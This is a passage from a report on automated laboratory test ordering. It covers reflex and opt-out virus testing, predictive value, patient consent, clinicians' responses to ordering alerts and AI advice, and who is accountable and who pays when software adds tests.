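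Hepatitis D infects only people who have hepatitis B, and it makes their liver disease much worse. European guidelines recommend testing everyone with hepatitis B for hepatitis D, but *Impact of Double Reflex Testing and Linkage to Treatment on Clinical Outcomes* estimates that only 6% to 20% of American patients with chronic hepatitis B are tested. A meta-analysis by Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), *Double reflex testing for anti-HDV antibody following an HBsAg-positive test result*, covers 28 studies of reflex testing, nine of which had a comparison group. In those nine, 98.0% of patients had the antibody test with reflex testing, compared with 39.7% without it. The paper concludes that reflex testing also significantly increased follow-up RNA tests, but its pooled risk ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.20. Only three studies reported whether infected patients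 reached a specialist, and they had six such patients between them. There is therefore strong evidence that reflex rules increase testing, but much weaker evidence that they improve patients' health.

*Screening Impact of Anti-HDV Reflex Testing Among HBsAg-Positive Individuals* (Regev-Sadeh, Neeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 988 hepatitis B patients in northern Israel from the five years before a reflex rule with 348 from the five years after. The share tested for hepatitis D rose from 57.5% to 93.1%, and the median wait for the test fell from 37.5 months to zero. The gap in diagnosis then moved to the follow-up RNA test. The budget did not cover automating it, so doctors had to order it for the 21 patients with antibodies whom the rule picked up. Follow-up records were incomplete, and the researchers could not establish how many of the 21 had an active infection.

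### Testing people whom nobody suspected

A reflex test follows up a result that already points to a disease, while opt-out testing includes patients who may have shown no sign of one. Since April 2022, emergency departments in parts of England with very high HIV rates have tested adults for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C if they are already having blood taken, unless they opt out. National guidance recommended that the ordering software add these tests to the routine blood set automatically, though some hospitals kept manual ordering.

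The official evaluation, *Public health evaluation of BBV opt-out testing in EDs in England* (2025), covers the first 33 months and has detailed results for 24 of the 34 departments.

| | HIV | Hepatitis C | Hepatitis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,377,299 | 1,060,035 | 879,724 |
| People with a positive result | 8,624 | 1,597 | 7,048 |
| People newly diagnosed | 719 | 831 | 3,667 |
| People tested for each new diagnosis | 1,916 | 1,276 | 240 |

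Almost three quarters of the newly diagnosed patients had no record of an earlier test for any of the three viruses. Of those with hepatitis C, only one in four reported a social risk factor such as injecting drugs or homelessness, compared with two in three of those diagnosed elsewhere. Doctors who tested only patients with obvious risks would have missed most of the hepatitis C cases in this group. The evaluation had no control group, so some of the newly diagnosed patients might have been diagnosed soon anyway. But half of the new HIV diagnoses came at a late stage, which suggests that other services had been missing these patients for years.

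NHS England's *NHS A&E blood testing finds 2000 unidentified HIV cases* (2026) puts the cost of an HIV test at around £6. At one new diagnosis per 1,916 people tested, each diagnosis costs about £11,500, not counting repeat tests or follow-up. The University of Bristol's *Emergency department opt-out testing programme saves lives and represents good value* reports that an economic evaluation published in June 2026 supports continuing the programme.

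The table also shows what automatic ordering misses. Of the 8,624 people with a positive HIV result, 7,422 (86%) already had a diagnosis and were in HIV care. Many could have told staff this if asked. Across the 21 departments with the most complete records, 155,135 people had another test for at least one of the viruses within six months. Some had a medical reason for the repeat, and others had gone to a different hospital, but better blocking would have prevented many of these tests.

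### Why it matters who is tested

A positive result is weaker evidence of disease in a person who was unlikely to have it. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 95% of people without it (its specificity). These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Patients a doctor suspects | Patients nobody suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
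| Share with the disease | 20% | 2% |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True positives (90% of these) | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False positives (5% of these) | 40 | 49 |
| PPV | 180 / 220 ≈ 82% | 18 / 67 ≈ 27% |

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but its PPV is lower in the second because that group has a tenth as many sick people and slightly more healthy people who can get a false positive.

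Now suppose that doctors test the 1,000 patients they suspect have the disease, and software adds the test for 9,000 others, of whom 2% have it. The added tests find 162 more patients with the disease, almost as many as the doctors' 180. They also add 441 false positives to the doctors' 40. Only 42% of all positive results in the hospital are now correct. Doctors who have learned that four in five positives are real will trust the new ones too much, especially if the lab report doesn't show who ordered the test.

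A second test can remove most of the false positives. If the 67 unsuspected patients with a positive result have another test of the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 16 true positives and two or three false ones remain, giving a PPV of about 87%. Infections suit automatic testing partly because good confirmatory blood tests exist for them. For PSA, the prostate marker that doctors wanted to discuss before the laboratory added it, the next step may instead be a scan or a biopsy. In infection testing, the first test also has to be very specific. Fewer than 1% of the patients in the English programme tested positive for HIV, so the real test must produce far fewer false positives than the hypothetical one. With a specificity of 95%, it would have produced about 5,000 false positives for every 100,000 people, and found about 50 new infections.

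The English data also show that more people must be tested to find each new case when testing widens to groups with lower prevalence. In sexual health clinics, where people often come because they think they may be at risk, there was one new HIV diagnosis for every 705 people tested. In the emergency departments, the figure was 1,423 for residents of areas with very high HIV rates, 2,555 for areas with high rates and 3,036 for areas with low rates.

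A test that no clinician chose may also bring less benefit than one a clinician did choose. Plunkett, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Opt-Out Testing for Hepatitis B*, compared patients found through opt-out testing at seven London emergency departments with patients referred in the usual ways. The programme more than doubled the number of specialist assessments. But the patients it found had less virus in their blood, and 14.4% of them started treatment during the study, compared with 36.5% of the others. Results from patients whom doctors chose to test could therefore overstate the benefit of wider testing.

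All this assumes that doctors are good at choosing whom to test, which isn't always true. If they are, testing everyone should lower the share of positive results. That happened in an Italian study cited by Regev-Sadeh and colleagues. When testing for hepatitis D rose from 16.4% to 100% of hepatitis B patients, the share with a positive result fell from 16.6% to 10.7%, although the number of cases rose from 14 to 52. In Regev-Sadeh and colleagues' own Israeli district, the share instead rose from 3.2% to 6.5%. The numbers are small, and the patients may have changed between the two periods. Still, doctors' suspicion seems to have added little there, since six of the seven Ethiopian-born patients with hepatitis D antibodies were found only under the reflex rule, although earlier research had already shown that this group was at higher risk.

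### What follows an unexpected result

An unexpected result can set off a cascade of further tests, visits and procedures. McDermott and colleagues list false positives, anxiety, unnecessary investigations and sometimes the wrong treatment as possible harms of needless tests. They add that doctors can overlook an important result among many unneeded ones. Okonkwo also mentions the cost of false positives. Neither paper reports how often any of this happens.

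The chance of a false alarm grows quickly with the number of tests. If software adds ten tests for a healthy person, each with a specificity of 95% and independent of the others, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Real blood tests are often related, so the true figure would differ. But a system that adds a long list of cheap tests will still produce many results that somebody has to explain.

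In the London hepatitis B study, the laboratories reported 983 positive results and 169 equivocal ones. By the end of the study, 144 of the patients with equivocal results had been retested, and only two were positive. The other 142 had been through a hepatitis scare and a repeat blood test for nothing. Among the patients with positive results, 660 had a specialist assessment, and nearly all of these had a scan to measure liver stiffness. About 16% of those scanned had significant scarring, two patients had liver cancer, and 95 started treatment. Most of this follow-up was worthwhile, since the infections were real and some untreated patients will still benefit from monitoring.

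Plunkett and colleagues did not follow similar patients who had no test, so their study can't show how much extra care the programme caused. The iLFT trial had a comparison group, and found that the odds of referral to hospital rose more than eightfold as diagnoses increased, but it did not separate useful referrals from needless ones. Doing so would require a trial that randomises whether the laboratory adds the test, then counts every later visit, scan and procedure in both groups. Such a trial seems essential for tests chosen by a trained model, because their benefits are much less certain than those of a hepatitis test.

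### A result without a plan

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a test is, but not whether anyone is ready to deal with the result. A doctor who orders a test usually has some idea of what to do if it is positive. If software orders it, the result may go to a doctor who did not expect it, has never discussed the disease with the patient, and may still have a legal duty to act.

Hospitals in the English programme dealt with this by sending positive results to specialist teams. In London, nurses from the liver service phoned each patient up to three times and then wrote to the patient and the GP. They reached 90% of the people with a positive hepatitis B result, and 97% of those who needed an assessment and could be reached had one, after an average of 90 days. Almost all patients newly diagnosed with HIV eventually reached a specialist, but only 42.2% did so within the national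 target of 14 days, compared with 66.3% of those diagnosed elsewhere in the same areas.

Whether a test result leads to care depends heavily on the patient, as an earlier scheme in Leeds shows. Smout, Phyu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world clinical effectiveness and sustainability of universal bloodborne virus testing*, report that 16 of the 17 patients who needed HIV care received it within six months. For hepatitis C, only 58 of 148 did, and 37 started treatment. More than half of the 148 were injecting drugs at the time. Specialist nurses searched for homeless patients through shelters and drug services, but the scheme still lost touch with most of the people it diagnosed with hepatitis C. A laboratory that let a model add tests without such a team would probably do worse.

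People who expect a result can also draw the wrong conclusion when they hear nothing. The English programme tells patients that no news is good news, but about 30% of eligible people had none of the virus tests, because they opted out or the test was never completed. A patient who saw the poster and heard nothing might wrongly believe that the test was negative and see no reason to have one later. Many hospitals have introduced procedures to reduce this risk.

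### A test the patient did not agree to

Patients usually agree to blood tests in general terms, without going through the list. That is reasonable for free T4, but an HIV result can affect a patient's relationships and how other people treat them, and the patient can't unlearn it.

Under what the Leeds hospital called "notional consent", posters and leaflets in six languages told patients about the virus tests, and staff did not have to ask for consent. The software selected the tests whenever a clinician ordered a common kidney test for someone aged 16 to 65, and showed any earlier results. The clinician could deselect the tests, and the hospital excluded patients who lacked the capacity to consent. Clinicians therefore had more control than most automatic orders allow, but the arrangement did not give any to patients who had not read the posters.

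Allison, May and colleagues (2026), in *Staff perspectives on implementing opt-out blood-borne virus testing in English emergency departments*, interviewed 23 staff involved in the national programme. One nurse said, "We just let the posters do the talking." A doctor worried that patients might not have seen the posters and might not know about the HIV test. Some staff asked for permission anyway, and a healthcare assistant refused to take the sample without it. Another assistant liked the programme because it would show whether she was at risk if she pricked herself with a used needle. Her concern is understandable, but the posters do not ask patients to accept the test for that purpose.

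It is hard to tell how many patients object, because the programme's records don't distinguish patients who opted out from patients whom staff forgot to test. Allison and colleagues describe public acceptance as high, but *A scoping review of the acceptability, feasibility and effectiveness*, which covers opt-out testing in British hospitals and similar settings, found only five studies specifically about attitudes to it, four of healthcare workers and one of the public.

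The strongest argument for the opt-out approach is that it treats everyone alike. Nobody has to disclose their sex life or drug use, and staff don't have to decide who looks like a person with HIV. This argument would not apply if a trained model added an HIV test only for patients with a high predicted probability of infection. Those patients could reasonably ask what the software had inferred about them. A poster would also be of little use if the model could choose among hundreds of tests, because patients couldn't learn from it which ones they were about to have.

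Genetic results raise a further problem because they also concern relatives, who have not agreed to the test. Even an ordinary blood test can raise this problem. iLFT, for example, measures alpha-1 antitrypsin, and a low level may point to an inherited condition. A GP who requests iLFT because a patient is tired may not think to mention this, and the patient may first learn of it from a report suggesting that siblings or children could also be affected.

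### The test that nobody ordered

Patients can complain about a test they didn't want, but those who needed a test and never had one often don't find out until they are seriously ill. In Leeds, two people whose HIV was found through the scheme died of complications of the disease during the evaluation. Their immune systems were already severely damaged when they reached the emergency department, and an earlier test might have saved them. *Public health evaluation of BBV opt-out testing in EDs in England* reports that 79% of the people newly diagnosed with any of the three viruses had been to an emergency department in the year before the programme started.

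Doctors can also omit a test when they already suspect the disease. At Dokuz Eylül University Hospital in Turkey, 99 patients with no earlier diagnosis tested positive for hepatitis C antibodies in 2025, but no one requested the RNA test, according to *Missed confirmatory HCV RNA testing in anti-HCV-reactive patients*. The case for an automatic test is very strong for these patients, because a doctor already wanted to know whether they had hepatitis C and the antibody result did not answer that. About half of such patients have an active infection, and drugs can cure most of them. The added test also spares the rest from worrying about an infection they no longer have.

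Opt-out HIV testing is harder to judge, because the patient may have come in with a broken wrist and nobody had asked about HIV. The late diagnoses and deaths probably justify having the software order the test, but they don't justify leaving the patient to find out from a poster when the person taking the blood could mention it in one sentence. Nobody seems to have measured how many patients would refuse if told in person.

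## Do clinicians check and refuse what the system proposes?

Researchers know more about how often clinicians refuse a system's proposals than about how often they check them, because an EHR can record every response to an alert. Most of the studies are about advice not to order a test.

### SmartAlert at Stanford

Many inpatients have a complete blood count every day under a repeating order that nobody has reconsidered. Stanford's SmartAlert uses a trained model to predict whether a patient's next count will be stable, which means within limits the developers set after interviewing 20 clinicians. If a doctor orders daily counts for a patient whose next count is predicted to be stable, an alert advises against them. The doctor can dismiss the alert and give a reason.

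*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised pilot that ran from August 2024 to March 2025 and covered 9,270 admissions to eight acute care units in two hospitals. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients whose doctor saw it had an average of 1.54 blood counts, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues report no adverse effect on secondary safety outcomes.

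That is reassuring, but the pilot could easily have missed a rare harm. The alert removed only about one blood count for every four patients it appeared for, and many of the 9,270 admissions probably had no alert. In an early analysis presented at a conference, only 635 of the 9,537 patients the software screened met the conditions for an alert.

The early analysis gives a closer view of what doctors did. Acharya, Liang and colleagues, in *Impact of a Machine Learning-Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering*, compared patients whose doctors saw the alert with patients for whom the software recorded it silently. In the silent group, 66% had another blood count within 28 hours. In the group with visible alerts, 47% did. (A summary of the poster prints 49%, but the 29% reduction it also reports fits 47%.)

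Nearly half the patients had another blood count soon after the alert advised against it. Doctors most often cited medical necessity when dismissing the alert, which shows little more than that they disagreed with it. Others mentioned an upcoming procedure, drugs that affect blood counts, symptoms they were monitoring, or their own view that the patient wasn't stable. Some of these reasons would hold even if the prediction was right. For example, a surgeon may want a fresh platelet count before an operation to confirm that nothing has changed.

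The silent group also shows that counting every omitted test as accepted advice can overstate the alert's effect. After a visible alert, 53% of patients had no further count within 28 hours, compared with 34% of patients whose doctors saw no alert. The alert therefore made a difference for about 19 patients in every 100, roughly a third of the 53 that counting every omitted test would suggest.

The safety results apply to the model and doctors working together, so they don't show that SmartAlert could safely cancel blood counts automatically. With advice, about 19 in every 100 patients went without a count they would otherwise have had, and their doctors could choose which patients those were. Automatic cancellation would also take the count away from the 47 in every 100 who still had one. Some of their doctors had considered the advice and rejected it, so these patients probably include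 the ones who needed the test most.

The model's limited accuracy is another reason for caution. When it predicted a stable count, the next one was stable 87% of the time. But the sensitivity and specificity in the conference abstract imply that about 83% of all the counts were stable, so a stable prediction added little information. The model also wrongly predicted that 56% of the unstable counts would be stable. Doctors who know the patient can make up for some of these errors, but they couldn't if ordering were automatic.

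### How often doctors follow the advice

Alerts about repeated tests are much older than SmartAlert, and most follow fixed rules. *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Bates and colleagues in which doctors saw a reminder if a test had been done recently or its result was still pending. *Once-per-visit alerts* (2019) covers 18 tests that patients seldom need twice during one hospital stay. In *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, Saxena, Yang and colleagues describe an alert at four New York University (NYU) hospitals that appears when a doctor orders a blood count after two stable ones within 72 hours.

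Two other studies concern blood tests for past or current infections. *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests* reports on hepatitis B tests in a heart surgery department. In *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support*, Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of alerts across Alberta, Canada. Doctors there see an alert when they order a test that an earlier result has made pointless or that the patient had a few days before.

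| Study | Unneeded or flagged tests not done, with the alert | The same, without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Weyant and colleagues (Alberta) | 99.4% | No comparison |
| Bates and colleagues | 73% | 49% |
| *Once-per-visit alerts* | 54.5% | No comparison |
| Acharya and colleagues (SmartAlert) | 53% of patients | 34% of patients |
| *Effects of automated alerts* (heart surgery) | 24% | No comparison |
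| Saxena and colleagues (NYU) | 19% | No comparison |

The range from 19% to 99% is too wide to be explained by the studies' different definitions of a dropped test. Much of the variation probably depends on how good the advice is. Doctors in Alberta accepted 98.2% of alerts about a hepatitis B test for immunity. The alert appeared when the patient had already tested immune or had taken the same test within a week. According to Weyant and colleagues, the heart surgery alert appeared after earlier negative results. A negative result can become positive after vaccination, so many of the doctors who repeated the test may have been right. Doctors in the heart surgery department accepted the alert more often when the earlier result was positive.

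At NYU the alert appeared 193,000 times in two and a half years, and doctors dropped the order in nearly 37,000 cases. When they kept the order, the reasons they typed most often were "trend", "Covid", "monitor" and "trending". Since the alert appears only after two steady results, "trend" is a weak reason unless the patient's illness is likely to change quickly. Doctors who typed it may have been repeating tests out of habit, which the alert was meant to discourage. Saxena and colleagues have not yet assessed whether reduced testing affected the quality of care.

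*Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance* (Baron, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined 60,399 duplicate-test alerts at eight hospitals in the Boston area. Clinicians were less likely to follow an alert if the patient's earlier result had been abnormal, which is often a good reason to repeat a test. They were also less likely to follow one outside a visit, such as during a phone call, and individual clinicians differed in how they responded.

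### Alert fatigue

Baron and colleagues used these differences to train a model that predicts whether a clinician will follow an alert, with an AUC of 0.82. By hiding the alerts that clinicians would probably ignore, the hospitals could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts, with fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. That trade-off seems good for duplicate blood tests. However, the model predicts only what the clinician will do, and an alert the clinician ignores may still be right. If a doctor dismissed every alert unread, the model would learn to predict that response, and the hospital would hide all of that doctor's alerts, including the few that matter.

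Some doctors dismiss alerts without reading them. The Cleveland Clinic blocks certain duplicate orders with a message that tells the doctor to phone the laboratory. Physician's Weekly reports that some doctors tried several times to click past this message before realising they couldn't. Gary Procop, who led the project, took this as a sign that they weren't reading it. If the software had let them through, the EHR would have recorded each click as an override, even though the doctor hadn't considered the advice.

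The evidence is less clear on whether doctors pay less attention as they see more alerts. *Once-per-visit alerts* reports that several factors were associated with compliance, including the total number of alerts a clinician had received. Weyant and colleagues found no loss of effect over the year they studied in Alberta, but they cite a study by Ancker and colleagues in which acceptance of three of six alerts gradually fell over three years.

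The SickKids researchers treat alert fatigue as a reason to order tests without asking clinicians, but there are less drastic remedies. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, studied a visual aid on the ordering screen that guides clinicians away from duplicates without interrupting them. Unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49% after it was introduced. The study only compared orders before and after, so other changes in the department may have contributed, but the result suggests that some duplicates are slips that doctors are glad to avoid.

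### What happens if the doctor does nothing

A doctor who ignores SmartAlert keeps a test she chose, but if she overlooks a test already ticked on the order form, she orders one she didn't choose.

The literature review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* defines a default as a pre-selected option that the doctor can change. The alternative is an active choice, in which no option is pre-selected and the doctor has to pick one.

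The clearest evidence comes from a hospital that wanted doctors to order more platelet counts after blood transfusions. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, reports that doctors ordered the count for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% when it was selected by default, and 7.5% after the researchers switched the default off to test its effect. Patients' needs can't have changed that much, so the default determined whether about half of them had the test. All nine default changes in the review improved the outcome their designers were aiming for. That is good if the designers are right about which tests patients need, but it also means that doctors can't be relied on to correct a bad default.

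A randomised trial at three UCLA hospitals in Los Angeles tested an alert for repeat HbA1c tests. When a doctor began to order the test within 30 days of the last one, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert or to usual care. The alert displayed the earlier result and removed the new order unless the doctor clicked "lab still needed". Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* that doctors signed 18 orders for 172 patients with the alert (10%) and 104 orders for 161 patients without it (65%). UCLA now uses the alert for all adult inpatients and has extended it to tests for blood fats and TSH.

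The alert introduced the default and the information at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. Doctors may have dropped the order after considering the recent result, or because dropping it took no effort. The number of refusals is also open to interpretation, because doctors clicked "lab still needed" for 34 patients (20%) but never signed the order for 16 of them. One doctor explained that the patient needed the repeat test because of a pancreas transplant, which can change blood sugar quickly. Sarkisian and colleagues did not assess whether the other repeats were justified.

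Removing a test from a menu also reduces orders for it, even though doctors can still find it elsewhere. In a randomised trial with family doctors, *The effect of a test ordering software intervention* reports that orders for tests removed from the basic menu fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations, compared with a fall from 33.8 to 30.8 in the control group. The new software also marked tests with green or red dots according to official recommendations, which may explain part of the difference.

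In a trial with 280 Belgian GPs, software suggested a set of tests once the GP had entered the reason for testing. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* reports that these suggestions, which followed published evidence, made the GPs' orders more appropriate without increasing diagnostic errors. GPs would be just as willing to accept suggestions from a trained model or language model that filled in the same form, whether or not those suggestions were as good.

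### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes it to limited attention. People have other things to do, and checking a system that is usually right seems a poor use of time. Most of the recent experiments with doctors concern diagnosis, so they show only indirectly how doctors would respond to wrong advice about tests.

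In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

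The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and others in which the expert was already wrong. The AI can mislead an expert only when the expert's first judgement was right and the AI's estimate was wrong, so the rate among those cases alone would be higher.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a large trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer, and were less accurate as a result, in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the cases where it was wrong. The overall harm was small because the model made few mistakes. Models that propose laboratory tests may make many more, as the Boston ferritin model probably would.

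Explanations don't seem to stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when pictures showed what the AI had relied on. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Language models write fluent explanations for almost anything, so doctors may find their wrong suggestions especially convincing. One 2026 paper is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

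Doctors can also reject good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But doctors using the AI were not clearly more accurate than the AI alone. If they had rejected only its wrong answers, they should have been more accurate than it was.

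These experiments used prepared cases. The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a Kenyan primary care provider whose clinicians used a language model called AI Consult. It reviewed their notes during the visit and marked serious concerns in red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the AI group made fewer errors in all four areas examined, including investigations, which covers tests. Clinicians who could see the warnings left a red one unresolved in 20% of visits, compared with 40% for those who could not. They acted on many of the warnings, but the unresolved ones could include both sound refusals and neglected advice.

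The gap in unresolved warnings appeared only after Penda had made the software more reliable and started actively encouraging its use. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with AI in the introductory period, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% lower in the main study. How a clinic introduces such a system may therefore matter as much as the advice the system gives.

### Why the override rate is not enough

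Doctors in Alberta overrode 146 of 23,053 alerts, or 0.6%. The simplest explanation is that the alerts were right, since nobody needs a second test for lifelong immunity, but Weyant and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have accepted some of them passively. For syphilis, doctors accepted all 9,599 alerts. In 404 cases they then ordered the alternative test the alert recommended, so they had probably read it. In the other cases, doctors may not have needed the alternative test, or may have accepted the alert without reading it.

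One of the Alberta alerts was probably wrong for some patients. It advised against testing for IgM antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus if the patient had already tested positive on a general test for core antibodies. But people who have just caught the virus also test positive on the general test, and the IgM test helps to distinguish a new infection from an old one. In August 2024, late in the study year, the laboratory limited the rule to patients whose positive result was more than six months old. Over the whole year, doctors overrode this alert in 8 of 124 cases, the highest override rate for any test in the study, and accepted it in the other 116. Nobody has reported how many of those 116 patients needed the test.

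To see what the override rate leaves out, suppose software proposes 1,000 tests on each of four wards, and a careful review could establish which proposals were right.

| Ward | Right proposals | Wrong proposals | Override rate | Wrong proposals refused | Right proposals refused | Wrong tests done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 10% | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 900 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 |
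| C | 990 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 900 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 9 | 99 |

Wards A and B have the same override rate, but only the doctors on ward A check effectively. They refuse 80% of the wrong proposals and about 2% of the right ones. Doctors on ward B refuse 10% of both, so they would do no worse if they refused every tenth proposal without looking at it. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, they let 90 wrong tests through and deprive 90 patients of a test they needed.

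Wards C and D also can't be told apart by their override rate, which is 1% on both. On ward C the software makes only ten mistakes, and the doctors catch nine of them. On ward D the doctors accept almost every proposal, and 99 patients have a test they shouldn't have had. Trying to raise the rate wouldn't help, because ward D could reach 10% by copying ward B.

A hospital therefore needs to know what share of wrong proposals its doctors refuse, and what share of right ones. To find out, it could ask reviewers to judge a random sample of proposals without telling them what the doctor decided. The sample must include accepted proposals, which nobody would otherwise look at again. On ward D, 99 of the 990 accepted tests were wrong, so a sample of 100 accepted tests would contain about ten wrong ones. A sample of the same size from ward C would probably contain none. Reviewers could read all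 the refusals, because there are few of them.

The reviewers will sometimes disagree about which tests were right, and they need to judge from what the doctor knew at the time, without seeing the result. Advice to omit a test is also hard to assess, because if a doctor follows SmartAlert and cancels a blood count, nobody can find out whether it would have been stable. In Stanford's silent group, testing continued as usual, so the researchers could compare many of the predictions with real results.

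Practice cases with deliberate errors, as in the diagnostic experiments, would measure more directly how many wrong proposals doctors catch. But doctors who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than on a busy ward, so the result would be closer to their best performance than to their usual one.

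## Who answers for a test the system ordered?

A doctor who signs a drafted order without checking it would find it hard to blame the software. Responsibility for an automatic order is less clear, because it involves four duties that usually go together: authorising the test, justifying it to whoever pays, running it correctly, and acting on the result.

Suppose a man of 70 tells his doctor that he is tired, and she orders a blood count from a commercial laboratory. A trained model, similar to the one tested in Boston, estimates a high probability that he needs a ferritin test, and the LIS adds one without telling her. His ferritin is low, but the doctor looks at his haemoglobin, which is just within the normal range, and misses the extra line in the report. A year later he learns that he has bowel cancer, which had been bleeding slowly and using up his iron. Earlier treatment might have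 cured him. The case shows how responsibility for ordering a test can be separated from responsibility for acting on its result.

| Duty | If the doctor had ordered ferritin | When the model adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the test | The doctor | Nobody, unless her request or a standing approval covers it |
| Justifying it to the payer | The laboratory, relying on her order | The laboratory, possibly with no order to rely on |
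| Running it correctly | The laboratory | The laboratory, and perhaps the supplier of the model |
| Acting on the result | The doctor | Probably the doctor, who doesn't know that a result is coming |

### Authorising the test

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.1241 Standard* (2023) requires a laboratory to have a written or electronic test request from an "authorized person". State law determines who that is. In Oregon, for example, a laboratory may examine specimens only for a physician, a dentist or someone else the law authorises to use the findings, according to the Oregon State Public Health Division's *Ordering & Reporting Medical and Non-Medical Laboratory Tests*. Because a model is not a person, the laboratory has to trace the ferritin test back to someone authorised to request it.

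If the doctor had chosen an item called "blood count, with ferritin if the software advises it", her request would plausibly cover both tests, as a GP's request for iLFT does. Otherwise the laboratory might rely on a standing approval from one of its own physicians. States differ on whether a physician who has never met the patient can authorise a test this way. Without either such a request or such an approval, the laboratory has run a test that nobody with authority requested.

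The patient's record can sometimes take the place of a doctor's order. The federal rule lets a chart serve as the request, and CMS's Medicare guidance, *Lab Test Order Requirements*, accepts an authenticated record that supports the doctor's intent to order specific tests. In a few of the Boston cases, a doctor's note mentioned ferritin but the order left it out. A laboratory that added ferritin for those patients would have a good argument that the doctor had wanted it, but not for the man in the example, whose doctor never thought about iron.

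The same rule covers software that reads paper forms. A laboratory that enters a request into its LIS must ensure the entry is accurate, and the rule makes no exception for forms that software reads with high confidence. If the software misreads a form, the laboratory is therefore responsible for the wrong test.

Request forms must also ask for the name of the person requesting the test and, "if appropriate, the individual responsible for using the test results". The rule therefore allows them to be different people. An LIS could enter the doctor's name as the user of the ferritin result, but she would not know about it unless someone told her.

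### Justifying it to the payer

At 70, the patient is probably insured by Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Medicare pays only for tests that are "reasonable and necessary". Under the regulation in eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, the physician who is treating the patient and will use the result must normally order a test for it to qualify. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, adds in *Physician's Orders for Diagnostic Laboratory Tests* that the order form needs no signature but the doctor must record her intent to have the test done. So Medicare should not pay for the man's ferritin test unless the doctor's request covered it.

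Medicare has long limited the tests a laboratory can add on its own. Under an older Medicare manual quoted by AAPC, an association of medical coders, a testing facility may not perform an additional test without a new order. The rule applied to patients who, like this man, were not being treated in a hospital. ICD10monitor, a trade publication on medical coding, explains how an exception works for scans. A radiologist who thinks a patient needs another scan should first try to reach the treating physician. If that fails, the radiologist may go ahead under certain conditions, including documenting that the first scan's abnormal result calls for another test. The exception would be hard to apply to a model that adds ferritin when the blood count is normal and no physician has reviewed it.

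Reflex tests have a clearer basis. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which investigates fraud, issued voluntary guidance in *Publication of OIG Compliance Program Guidance for Clinical Laboratories* (1998). It advises laboratories to state on the request form the condition that triggers a reflex test. The laboratory at UCSF, a university hospital in San Francisco, lists its reflex criteria in a manual and lets clinicians decline optional reflex tests when they order.

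"Free T4 if TSH is abnormal" fits this guidance easily. A form could also list "ferritin if the model's probability exceeds 0.10", but the doctor could not tell which of her patients would get the test. Under the guidance, the form should also promote "conscious ordering" and ensure that the doctor has independently decided whether each test the laboratory bills for is needed, which she can't do for a test she doesn't know about.

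Standing approvals are a weak basis for payment, even where they count as authorisation under state law. HHS OIG discourages standing orders because they have often led to abuse. It accepts them for an extended course of treatment, provided they expire on a fixed date, but says they are not usually enough to show that a test was necessary. A laboratory could therefore be allowed to run the ferritin test but not to bill Medicare for it.

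HHS OIG also says that a laboratory can't increase or decrease the number of services in a physician's order without the physician's express consent. Read literally, this would prohibit many of the rules that cancel early repeat tests. But it was probably not aimed at such rules, because it comes from a passage on billing codes and a laboratory has nothing to bill for a test it cancels.

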